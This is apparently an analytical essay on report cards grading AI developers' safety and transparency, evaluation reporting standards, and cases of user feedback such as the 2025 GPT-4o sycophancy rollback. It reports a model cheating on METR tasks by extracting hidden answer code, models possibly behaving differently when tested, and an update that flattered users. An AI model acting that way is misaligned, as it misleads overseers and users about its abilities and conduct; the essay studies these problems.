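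This is the clearest sign that a report card has changed what AI developers do. The researchers asked the developers to write the reports in which the information appeared, and spent months discussing the answers with many of them. Some of the information might have come out anyway, but probably not in the same few months and in the same format. The card changed what developers published, but there is no evidence that it changed how they built or tested their models.

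The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because part of it came from grading different companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new that year and averaged about 22. Of the nine developers graded in both years, Wan and colleagues give the size of the change for eight, whose scores fell by about six points on average. The score of the ninth, AI21 Labs, also fell slightly. So only about a third of the 17-point fall came from lower scores among companies graded in both years.

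In 2025, scores based on reports written by the researchers were about half as high as those based on developers' own reports. Developers know things about themselves that outsiders can't find, though those that decline to write a report may also be more secretive. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and Mistral's score dropped from 55 to 18. Among the other six developers with published changes, the average fell by less than one point.

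Some companies' scores rose or fell by much more than that small average. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, gained 16. Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14.

Even these changes are uncertain, because the researchers deliberately made some of the new questions stricter. A developer used to get a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A developer could therefore publish the same information in both years and lose points. Stricter questions can't explain IBM's gain, but they may explain some of the losses at Meta and OpenAI.

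The best evidence of a real decline comes from cases where a developer had answered a question and later stopped answering it:

- AI21 Labs had disclosed the size of its training data, and the computing power and energy it used, but did not do so for its 2025 model.
- OpenAI had named its supplier of computing power, then gave no answer.
- Meta had stated how many chips it used for training. In 2025 it gave the type and the total hours of use, but not the number.
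- OpenAI had explained in detail how it enforced its rules for users. The equivalent document for its later model o3 covered the subject much more briefly.

Wan and colleagues link these withdrawals to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. Google told them that publishing its computing figures could reveal trade secrets to competitors. This kind of risk stops the unravelling process, in which everyone is supposed to assume the worst about a company that stays silent.

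Six developers have appeared in all three editions. Of these, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. Amazon and AI21 Labs started at the bottom, but Amazon gained 27 points and AI21 Labs gained 41. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the same industry association, ended up in the middle of the full table. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a bad ranking but see little benefit in a very good one. That would resemble the Welsh schools, where ending the league tables affected only schools below the top quarter. If so, cards like this one may improve the worst performers without giving the best a reason to stay ahead.

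### Developers that did not take part

In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers that the researchers contacted wrote a transparency report. In 2025, only seven of 23 did. The researchers graded six of the others anyway because they were too important to leave out. The remaining ten got no score. Stability AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) never replied, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined.

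One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

Refusing to take part can be sensible for a developer that expects a score of 20, unless the public treats a missing score as a bad one. Leaving such companies out of the average also makes the industry look more open than it is. The AI Safety Index avoids this by grading developers whether or not they cooperate, but it has less evidence about those that don't.

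### How developers have responded to their grades

The AI Safety Index meets most of Hibbard's conditions for a report card that works through reputation. It ranks developers, uses easily understood grades, and comes out about twice a year. The press also covers it. The news agency AFP's story on the July 2026 edition appeared in several outlets, including Digital Journal, as *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), and NDTV, as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. NDTV's version swapped the positions of Z.ai and DeepSeek, so some readers were misinformed about which company came fifth and which came eighth. The last condition, that managers care what the public thinks, is harder to check.

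Five of the nine developers answered the 2026 survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Some gave details they had not published, such as the terms of their whistleblowing policies. Developers get credit just for answering, so answering shows that they think the card is worth some staff time but doesn't show that they are any safer.

Meta looks like the strongest example of a company responding to its report card. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, it rose from sixth to fourth and its grade went from D to D+. The experts noted that it had carried out more evaluations, both internally and with outsiders, and that its new framework described possible threats in more detail. Meta's rank rose partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But the experts graded on an absolute scale, so the better grade suggests that Meta itself had improved or at least published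 more.

xAI went the other way, from a D to an F, and for the first time since the Index began it did not answer the survey. Its silence cost it marks directly and left the experts with less to assess. The 2026 edition also had two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The experts criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images, including of children. The lower grade therefore reflects some mixture of worse conduct, missing evidence and new questions, and the published letters do not separate them.

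Mistral, which first appeared in July 2026 and came last, told AFP that the Index did not suit its way of developing models. According to NDTV, it develops open models, which anyone can download and alter. The objection has some merit for indicators such as whether a developer prevents users from removing a model's safeguards, because a company can do little about that once people have their own copy. But it explains little of Mistral's grade, since Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open models and scored more than twice as high. Mistral lost marks for having no safety framework and no published whistleblower policy, and it could publish both without changing how it releases models. Stelling and colleagues list it among the companies that promised a framework at Seoul and had not published one.

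### Pledges that developers weakened while being graded

The Seoul commitments and the early frameworks led outsiders to expect that a developer would stop if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reports that the four highest-ranked developers in the Index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

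Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks line by line. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders attack its safeguards to find weaknesses. By August, it said only that it "may" give outsiders access to fuller versions of its publications. The draft also set specific limits on what a model could do before the company took action. xAI removed these limits from the final version, a month after releasing a model whose hacking abilities exceeded them.

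Google DeepMind made similar changes. One of its thresholds had been a model that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new version refers to a substantial acceleration over historical rates, which is much harder for an outsider to check. It also lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk competitors' models already pose.

Neither company clearly explained these changes. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic published its reasons at length when it dropped its promise of a unilateral pause. A company may have good reasons to revise a promise it made before it understood the subject, and its internal practice may not have changed. But if it gives no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it is correcting a mistake or weakening its commitment.

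The Index did not penalize these retreats much. One expert wrote that Anthropic's change had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, but Anthropic kept its overall C+ and got the highest grade for its framework. Its overall score may have fallen slightly within the C+ range. A developer could still reasonably conclude that it can drop its most demanding promise and keep first place.

The demand for a pause also differs from the demands in earlier report cards. A restaurant that cleans its kitchen gains customers whatever the restaurant next door does. A developer that stops training models while its competitors continue falls behind, and may not make the world much safer if they build the same thing a few months later. According to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that all the leading companies stop together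 on terms everyone can verify. Grading each company separately can shame one for continuing, but it can't guarantee that the others will stop.

### Why these changes do not reveal the cards' effect

Developers have published more in some years and less in others, and one or two have improved their grades. It is hard to tell how much of this the cards caused, because they cover nearly all the leading developers, which leaves no good comparison group. Those they leave out are mostly smaller, make less capable models, or refused to take part, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what Anthropic or Meta would have done without a grade. The sample is also tiny, since the AI Safety Index had only nine developers in July 2026, and one of them was new.

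New laws are the most obvious rival explanation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks. They can comply by following a code of practice under which they send their frameworks to regulators. These duties took effect in August 2025, with penalties due a year later. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The Future of Life Institute itself connects the fuller frameworks of 2026 with the approaching legal deadlines. Meta's better framework could be a response to its poor grade, to the law or to both.

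In 2025, developers that had signed the European code, at least in part, scored 11.2 points higher on the Transparency Index than those that had not. This gap is weak evidence that the law made developers more transparent, because the code came out halfway through the grading and Wan and colleagues don't think it had affected the scores yet. More likely, companies that were already willing to disclose information were also willing to sign.

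Other pressures changed over the same period. Models became more capable, which gave developers more reason to test them and more to lose by revealing how they built them. Lawsuits over copyright discouraged companies from describing their training data. There is no comparison group like Ontario's delayed hospitals, which improved before they had their own results. A rise from D to D+ is therefore weak evidence that report cards changed how developers behave.

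The same problem makes it hard to conclude that the cards have failed. Developers weakened their pledges while outsiders were grading them, but they might have weakened them sooner or further if nobody had been comparing versions.

A rater could get better evidence by randomising which parts of the card it publishes for each company. SaferAI has 780 scores, one for each developer on each criterion, each with a suggestion for improvement. It could publish the scores and suggestions for a random half of the criteria for each developer immediately and hold back the rest for a year. If the developer then improved its framework more on the published half, a new law would be an unlikely explanation, because chance would have spread the law's requirements across both halves. The test would not measure the effect of an overall grade or ranking, which executives may care about most. Developers could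 also read the criteria and work on the half with unpublished scores.

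## What a standard report card on AI safety evaluations would need

Today's report cards mostly grade what AI developers disclose about their safety evaluations. They do not compare the results, and nobody could currently do that reliably, because each developer chooses its own tests, runs them in its own way, and often leaves out details that would change how a reader understands the score.

### What should come with each result

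*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a 28-point checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks). It draws on advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting the minimum, and zero otherwise. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common file format for AI test results of all kinds, which also records whether the developer or someone else ran the test.

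Together, the two standards cover nine things a reader needs to know before comparing two developers:

| Field | What the card should give | What could mislead a reader without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and whether it is the one on sale | An early, weaker version can make the released one look safe |
| Safeguards | On, off or both, and whether testers tried to get round them | A refusal to answer can look like ignorance |
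| Task set | Which questions, how many, and in what format | Two developers may use one name for an easy and a hard test |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, time limits and attempts allowed | A low score may reflect a lack of effort by the testers |
| Number of runs | Every run, with the average and the extremes | A lucky run can pass for the usual result |
| Human baseline | Who the people were, how long they had, what they scored | A score of 60% could be a novice's or an expert's |
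| Uncertainty | A confidence interval | A chance gap can look like a real one |
| Who ran the test | The developer or an outsider, and who could block publication | Self-assessment can look like an independent check |
| Decision | Which result would have changed the developer's plans, and what it did | A test that could change nothing can look like a precaution |

A card needs results from tests with safeguards on, to show what an ordinary user could get from the model, and with safeguards off, to show what someone could get after defeating them. Unexpectedly, a model can also score higher with its safeguards on. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that did so on two tests, possibly because removing the safeguards had damaged its abilities.

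For the decision field, a developer should tell an outsider before the test which results would change its conclusion. It might state that a score below the novices' average of 60% would rule out expert-level help in a laboratory. This would make it harder for the developer to move the threshold after seeing the score. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to disclose how long their safety staff had to consider the results before release.

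Some of these details could help someone build a weapon. The checklist lets a developer leave them out if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms this in the report.

Like the Transparency Index, the checklist grades only disclosure, so full marks would not mean that a model is safe. It also leaves out attempts by experts to break the safeguards and human uplift trials, which may be the most realistic evidence on misuse. A complete card would need fields for both.

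### What developers report now

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed at the time, and developers had written them before the checklist existed. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. No report included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

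Google's report compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that Gemini had outscored them on three of six tests and might have matched them on the rest. That is much more worrying than an improvement over the last version. But the experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests, on virology, than Gemini had, so the comparison was not quite fair.

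*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 public results for 5,816 models, looking for a few basic settings needed to rerun a test, such as the maximum length of an answer. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider reported a result, the developers gave none of these settings and the outsiders gave about 17%. Most of the tests measure general ability, so the figures may not describe safety reports well. Some settings may also appear in documents that the researchers' software did not collect.

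Independent repeats are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had measured the same pair, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Chance could explain some of those differences, because the threshold doesn't account for how noisy each test is.

### Why everyone must run the test in the same way

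Better documentation would let readers see that two scores came from different procedures, but they still could not compare them.

OpenAI's report on o3 gave the model's score on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Both o3 and an older model, o1, scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, the non-profit that designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version could no longer distinguish between the models. Anyone relying on it would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at a potentially dangerous skill, when it was clearly better.

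The software around a model can matter even more than the questions. Testers call this software a harness. It gives the model its task, carries out its actions, and determines what it can remember from one step to the next. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games reports scores for one model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses:

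| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness using OpenAI's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the model can keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. The best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. They came from different effort settings, but the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

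News reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, acknowledged making this mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

Scoring rules can have an equally large effect. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating:

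| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

None of the three is obviously right. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, but nobody saw it do that. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the figures robust and relied partly on other test scores and the general trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

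ARC-AGI-3 and the time horizon measure ability, so neither shows how much harm a model could do or whether its safeguards work. But a test of whether a model can break into a computer network also needs a harness and a rule about cheating. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires extra precautions once a model scores 80% on such a test. A model that scores 63% with one harness and 99% with another would need those precautions only with the second harness. A developer that wants to avoid the precautions therefore has a reason to choose the harness that gives the lower score, even though it would choose the other to advertise the model's ability.

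A safety card could publish two clearly labeled scores, as ARC Prize now does. One would come from a shared harness, to allow a fair comparison between developers. The other would come from a test with the best tools available, which would be a better basis for deciding on precautions because a capable attacker would use those tools too. Tests of safeguards would need to fix the amount of effort attackers put in, since a filter that stops an amateur with an afternoon may not stop an expert with a month. The card should report the rate of cheating separately, because a model that breaks the rules of a test may break other rules.

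### One grade or several

Even perfectly comparable scores would not settle which developer should rank first. For example, developer A might score 80 for preventing biological misuse and 40 for preventing cyberattacks, while developer B scores 55 and 60, respectively.

| Weight on biology and cyber | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 60 | 57.5 |
| 30% and 70% | 52 | 58.5 |

If *w* is the weight on biology, A leads when

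80*w* + 40(1 − *w*) > 55*w* + 60(1 − *w*),

or when *w* is more than about 44%. The test results cannot determine whether the weight should be 40% or 50%. That is a judgement about which danger matters more, and reasonable people will disagree.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) shows how much such choices can affect a ranking. It scored the public documents on 50 models for under $3 in total, using the majority view of three language models on how fully the documents covered each topic. Safety evaluation makes up 25% of the total score, and critical risks, such as weapons and child safety, make up another 20%. Yet a provider gets four points for describing a model's architecture and only one for publishing the results of experts' attempts to break it. The paper describes 23 topics, but its table of weights lists 36.

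Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the leading developers, at around 80%, but it came last of the five developers graded by the AI Safety Index, the Transparency Index and SaferAI. The Atlas may have covered different documents, and it also rewards completeness on many subjects unrelated to danger.

Reuel and colleagues give no grades or rankings. Their cards show separately who reported a result, which settings are missing, and whether other results agree with it. Developers can therefore see what to fix, and a strength in one area cannot hide a serious weakness in another.

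But the research on hospitals suggests that report cards get much of their power from rankings the public can easily understand. Few journalists will write about a list of missing settings. A single grade would probably attract more attention, even if some of it went to the wrong problem.

Ranking developers separately on each major danger seems the best compromise. Developer B would come second on biology and first on cyberattacks, and both facts would fit in a headline. A publisher that also wants an overall ranking could show how much the weights would have to change to alter the order. In the AI Safety Index, for example, Meta ranks above Z.ai overall but got a lower grade for current harms, so a large enough weight on current harms would put Z.ai ahead.

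### How developers could game the card

If a developer knows the questions, it can train its model on them. A model might learn to refuse the exact requests in a safeguard test and still answer them when they are reworded. Outside testers can reduce this risk by keeping most questions secret and replacing some each year. If a model scores 90% on old questions and 60% on new ones of equal difficulty, it has probably learned the old questions. Secrecy makes it harder for others to judge whether the questions are good, which is one reason to publish a representative example.

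A developer could also choose which results to publish. Suppose a model averages 60% on a test of dangerous knowledge, with a standard deviation of five points between runs. The lowest score in ten runs would be about 52% on average, so a developer could make the model look less dangerous by publishing only that run, without falsifying anything. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies that tested several versions of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. Those cases involved tests of general ability, but developers also have an incentive to select safety results, as did nursing homes that left serious falls out of their own reports.

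To make selective reporting harder, a developer could register the test and the planned number of runs with an outsider beforehand, then publish every result. This works only if the outsider can find out about unregistered tests, which probably requires access to the developer's records or protection for staff who disclose such tests.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use, so even an honest developer could publish a misleading result.

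### Who could check the results and act on them

Outside evaluators already run some tests, but usually on terms the developer sets. METR signed a confidentiality agreement for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information, and did not change its conclusions. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. SecureBio has published its own reports on some models, which readers can compare with the developers' accounts.

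*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends legal protection for outside evaluators and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. Incident reports could help test the card, much as hospital admissions helped researchers test restaurant grades. If developers with good scores had just as many incidents per user as those with poor scores, the scores would probably be measuring the wrong things. Catastrophes are too rare for this check, but fraud and smaller cyberattacks may be common enough.

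Governments have more power than evaluators, though their rules differ in what the public gets to see.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, order a developer to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but they need not publish the results of safety evaluations. Developers that signed the code of practice send the regulator reports on their models and publish summaries when needed to deal with serious risks.

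California's transparency law comes closer to what a public card needs. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. It can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger the public. California has legislated separately on AI auditors. Rules for auditors matter because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

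New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

Annual audits begin in Illinois in 2028 and could verify whether a developer ran the tests it claims to have run. Their value for a public report card will depend on how much of the auditors' findings outsiders can read.

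Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to publish anything.

The European and Californian rules largely let developers choose their own tests, so the rules will produce more documents but not necessarily comparable scores. A regulator could make scores comparable by requiring all developers to run one short set of common tests alongside their own. It could also treat a poor score as a reason to inspect, which would give the card some of the force that the threat of dismissal gave England's star ratings.

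### A trial with nine developers

The Future of Life Institute could use the AI Safety Index for the kind of trial suggested earlier for SaferAI's scores, in which chance decides which of each developer's scores become public. With 37 indicators and nine developers, there would be 333 combinations. The trial could work like this:

1. Graders score every developer on every indicator. The Index currently grades only whole domains, so this would be new.
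2. Each developer privately receives all of its scores, with a suggestion for improving each one.
3. For each developer, chance selects about half of the scores for publication. The publisher compares them with other developers' published scores and promotes them to the press.
4. A year later, graders who do not know which scores were public score everything again.
5. Researchers compare the improvement in each developer's public scores with that in its private ones.

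Because developers would know all their scores, the difference would measure what publicity adds to private feedback. Hibbard and colleagues tried to measure this in Wisconsin, but they did not choose the hospitals in the public report at random.

A trial with 167 public and 166 private scores would have a smallest detectable effect of about 0.31 standard deviations, according to the formula used for the Ugandan clinics. If a fifth of the private scores improved during the year, and publicity raised that share to a third among the public scores, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

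This calculation is optimistic because it treats the scores as independent, when a developer that rewrites its safety framework may improve four indicators at once. Researchers could instead publish or withhold each developer's scores for a whole domain, but six domains and nine developers make only 54 groups. The smallest detectable effect would then be about 0.76 standard deviations of the domain scores, so the trial could easily miss a useful effect.

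Effects could also spill over between the two halves. If an embarrassing public score leads a company to hire more safety staff, they will probably improve its private scores as well, and the trial will underestimate the benefit. If the company instead moves staff away from the private indicators, the trial will overestimate it. For example, if public scores rose by 10 points and private ones fell by 5, the trial would show an effect of 15 points, although the average score had risen by only 2.5. Comparing the private scores with their earlier trend might reveal this, but would require several years of data.

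Developers could undermine the design by publishing their private scores when those scores are good. The publisher would also have to exclude urgent dangers from the trial, because it would be wrong to hide a serious flaw from the public for a year to preserve a comparison. Like the SaferAI version, the trial would not test the effect of an overall rank.

Finally, if the graders relied only on company documents, publicity might improve only the documents. To show whether the models or their safeguards had changed, outsiders would need to run new tests for at least some indicators, using the same protocol in both years.

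## Cases of user, public and staff feedback to AI developers

Unlike the Ugandan clinic programmes, none of the three main report cards on AI developers organises the public to discuss the results. But developers do hear from users, researchers and their own staff, and some of this feedback has changed what they do.

### Who can see what

A clinic serves the villages around it. An AI developer's community is harder to define, and its members see very different things:

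| Group | What they can observe | What they can do to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The model's tone, mistakes and refusals | Cancel subscriptions, complain in public |
| People affected who are not users | Harm that reaches them, such as fraud or a fake sexual image, often without knowing which model made it | Sue, or go to a regulator or the press |
| Outside researchers | Whatever they can get the model to do, but rarely the developer's own tests | Report a flaw, and publish it |
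| Employees | Skipped tests, rushed releases, internal warnings | Object, resign, or tell a regulator or the press |

Unlike patients, who can see that a nurse is absent, chatbot users can't tell when nobody has checked whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, because the chatbot answers ordinary questions just as well either way. Usually only employees would know, and they risk their jobs by speaking up.

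Paying users have leverage that the Ugandan patients lacked, because the company loses money when they leave. People who do not use the model, such as someone whose face appears in a fake image, are in the weakest position because they have no subscription to cancel.

### A flattering update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by scoring its answers and making the kinds that score well more likely. The score combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

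A small change in weights can be enough. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If *w* is the weight on approval, the flattering answer wins when

6(1 − *w*) + 9*w* > 8(1 − *w*) + 5*w*,

or when *w* is more than a third. Below that, training favours frankness.

Users also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the users who tried it in a small comparison seemed to like it, and the company gave more weight to the users' response.

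OpenAI began rolling out a new version of its model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version praised people too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Many users posted examples online. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

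This is OpenAI's own account, which lists user feedback as only one of the signals the company was watching that weekend, so the complaints may not have been the only cause. The company can also act quickly without complaints. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in June 2025 it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, within a week because automated monitoring had found more flagged content.

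Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user ratings were good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI has kept these promises.

### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users complained that the new model was cold. When Sam Altman, the chief executive, took questions on Reddit, complaints filled the thread (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). The thread was probably the closest the affair came to an interface meeting, though it produced no agreed plan.

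Altman had said by Sunday 10 August that GPT-4o would come back, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) dates his announcement of its return to the following Tuesday. In a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities.

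Some of the objections were practical. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, quotes people who had built their work around GPT-4o's habits and lost that effort without notice. Others had lost something more like a companion. One user quoted in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) wrote of losing their only friend overnight.

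A lasting effect is better documented in this case. OpenAI (2026) says the protest directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users control warmth and enthusiasm and choose styles such as "Friendly".

Whether the change was good for everyone is less clear. Someone who depends too heavily on a chatbot has a strong reason to fight for it, so we can't judge from the strength of a protest whether the attachment is healthy. Altman told reporters that "way under" 1% of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT. But about 700 million people used it each week, so even 0.1% would be 700,000 people.

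In October 2025 OpenAI revised its published rules for its models to discourage emotional reliance on them. It also updated GPT-5, with guidance from mental health experts, to respond better to people in distress. Both the experts and the protesters wanted a caring chatbot, but the experts wanted it to encourage people to engage with their lives outside the chat.

The protesters' success was temporary. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, Altman promised plenty of notice if the model ever left again. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. The reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that figure includes free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, it understates the model's popularity among those who could.

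By then the protest had become a campaign called Keep4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classifies about 57,400 of the campaign's posts by theme. About 30% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and 11% were about collective action. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement anyway. In May 2026 it gave 90 days' notice for retiring its o3 model and 30 days' for GPT-4.5. This may be a response to complaints about short notice, though the company did not give that reason.

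OpenAI reversed both decisions within days, partly because it had an older model ready to switch back on. A missing safety evaluation can't be fixed as quickly, because someone must design the test, run it and act on the result. In both cases, users pushed the company towards qualities they could notice in a conversation. In April, their ratings had pushed it towards a more flattering model before their complaints helped to reverse the change.

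### Public votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by users' preferences. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calculates scores from millions of these votes, adjusting for the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale, a model *d* points ahead of another should win 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, or 64% with a 100-point lead.

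*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million contests and 243 models and found that Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta privately tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of several scores favors lucky results, as it would with repeated runs of a safety test. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good and their scores equally noisy, luck alone would have put the best score about 21 points above the model's true level. That advantage is modest, raising the share of contests won from 50% to about 53%, but it can move a model several places.

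LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the two scores were within the margin of error, that any developer could test privately, and that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes arrive. It puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also fairly objects to a simulated gain of more than 100 points, because the researchers had chosen how much the simulated scores would vary. Singh and colleagues give the simulated gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

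The margin of error doesn't resolve the main criticism, though, because picking the best of many noisy scores exploits that error. Fresh votes also can't remove the other advantage of private testing, which is learning what voters like. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model it entered was customised to appeal to human voters. A high score for such a model may reflect charm as much as usefulness, like the approval ratings for the flattering GPT-4o.

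Developers can also train on the questions visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't measure the gain in real votes.

Both sides have an interest. LMArena was defending its own product, and the researchers disclose that several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

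The criticism changed how Arena behaves. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, Arena marks the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and lists the models it has retired. But it still lets developers test many versions without publishing every score, the practice Singh and colleagues most wanted to end. Willison argues that this encourages developers to game the ranking and hides useful information about how well they are doing.

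Other people can try to manipulate the votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes such an attack. The researchers told the operators about it in August 2024 and helped them develop defences.

### Reports of flaws and incidents

An outside researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a model often doesn't know whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and public databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. When a flaw affects several companies' models, the researcher may have to report it to each company separately, since there is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors or make them public.

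After consulting 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to many recipients. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

Disclosure can change a product. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that they could extract part of a commercial language model through the interface sold to customers. OpenAI and Google, which had an interest in keeping their models secret, changed their interfaces in response.

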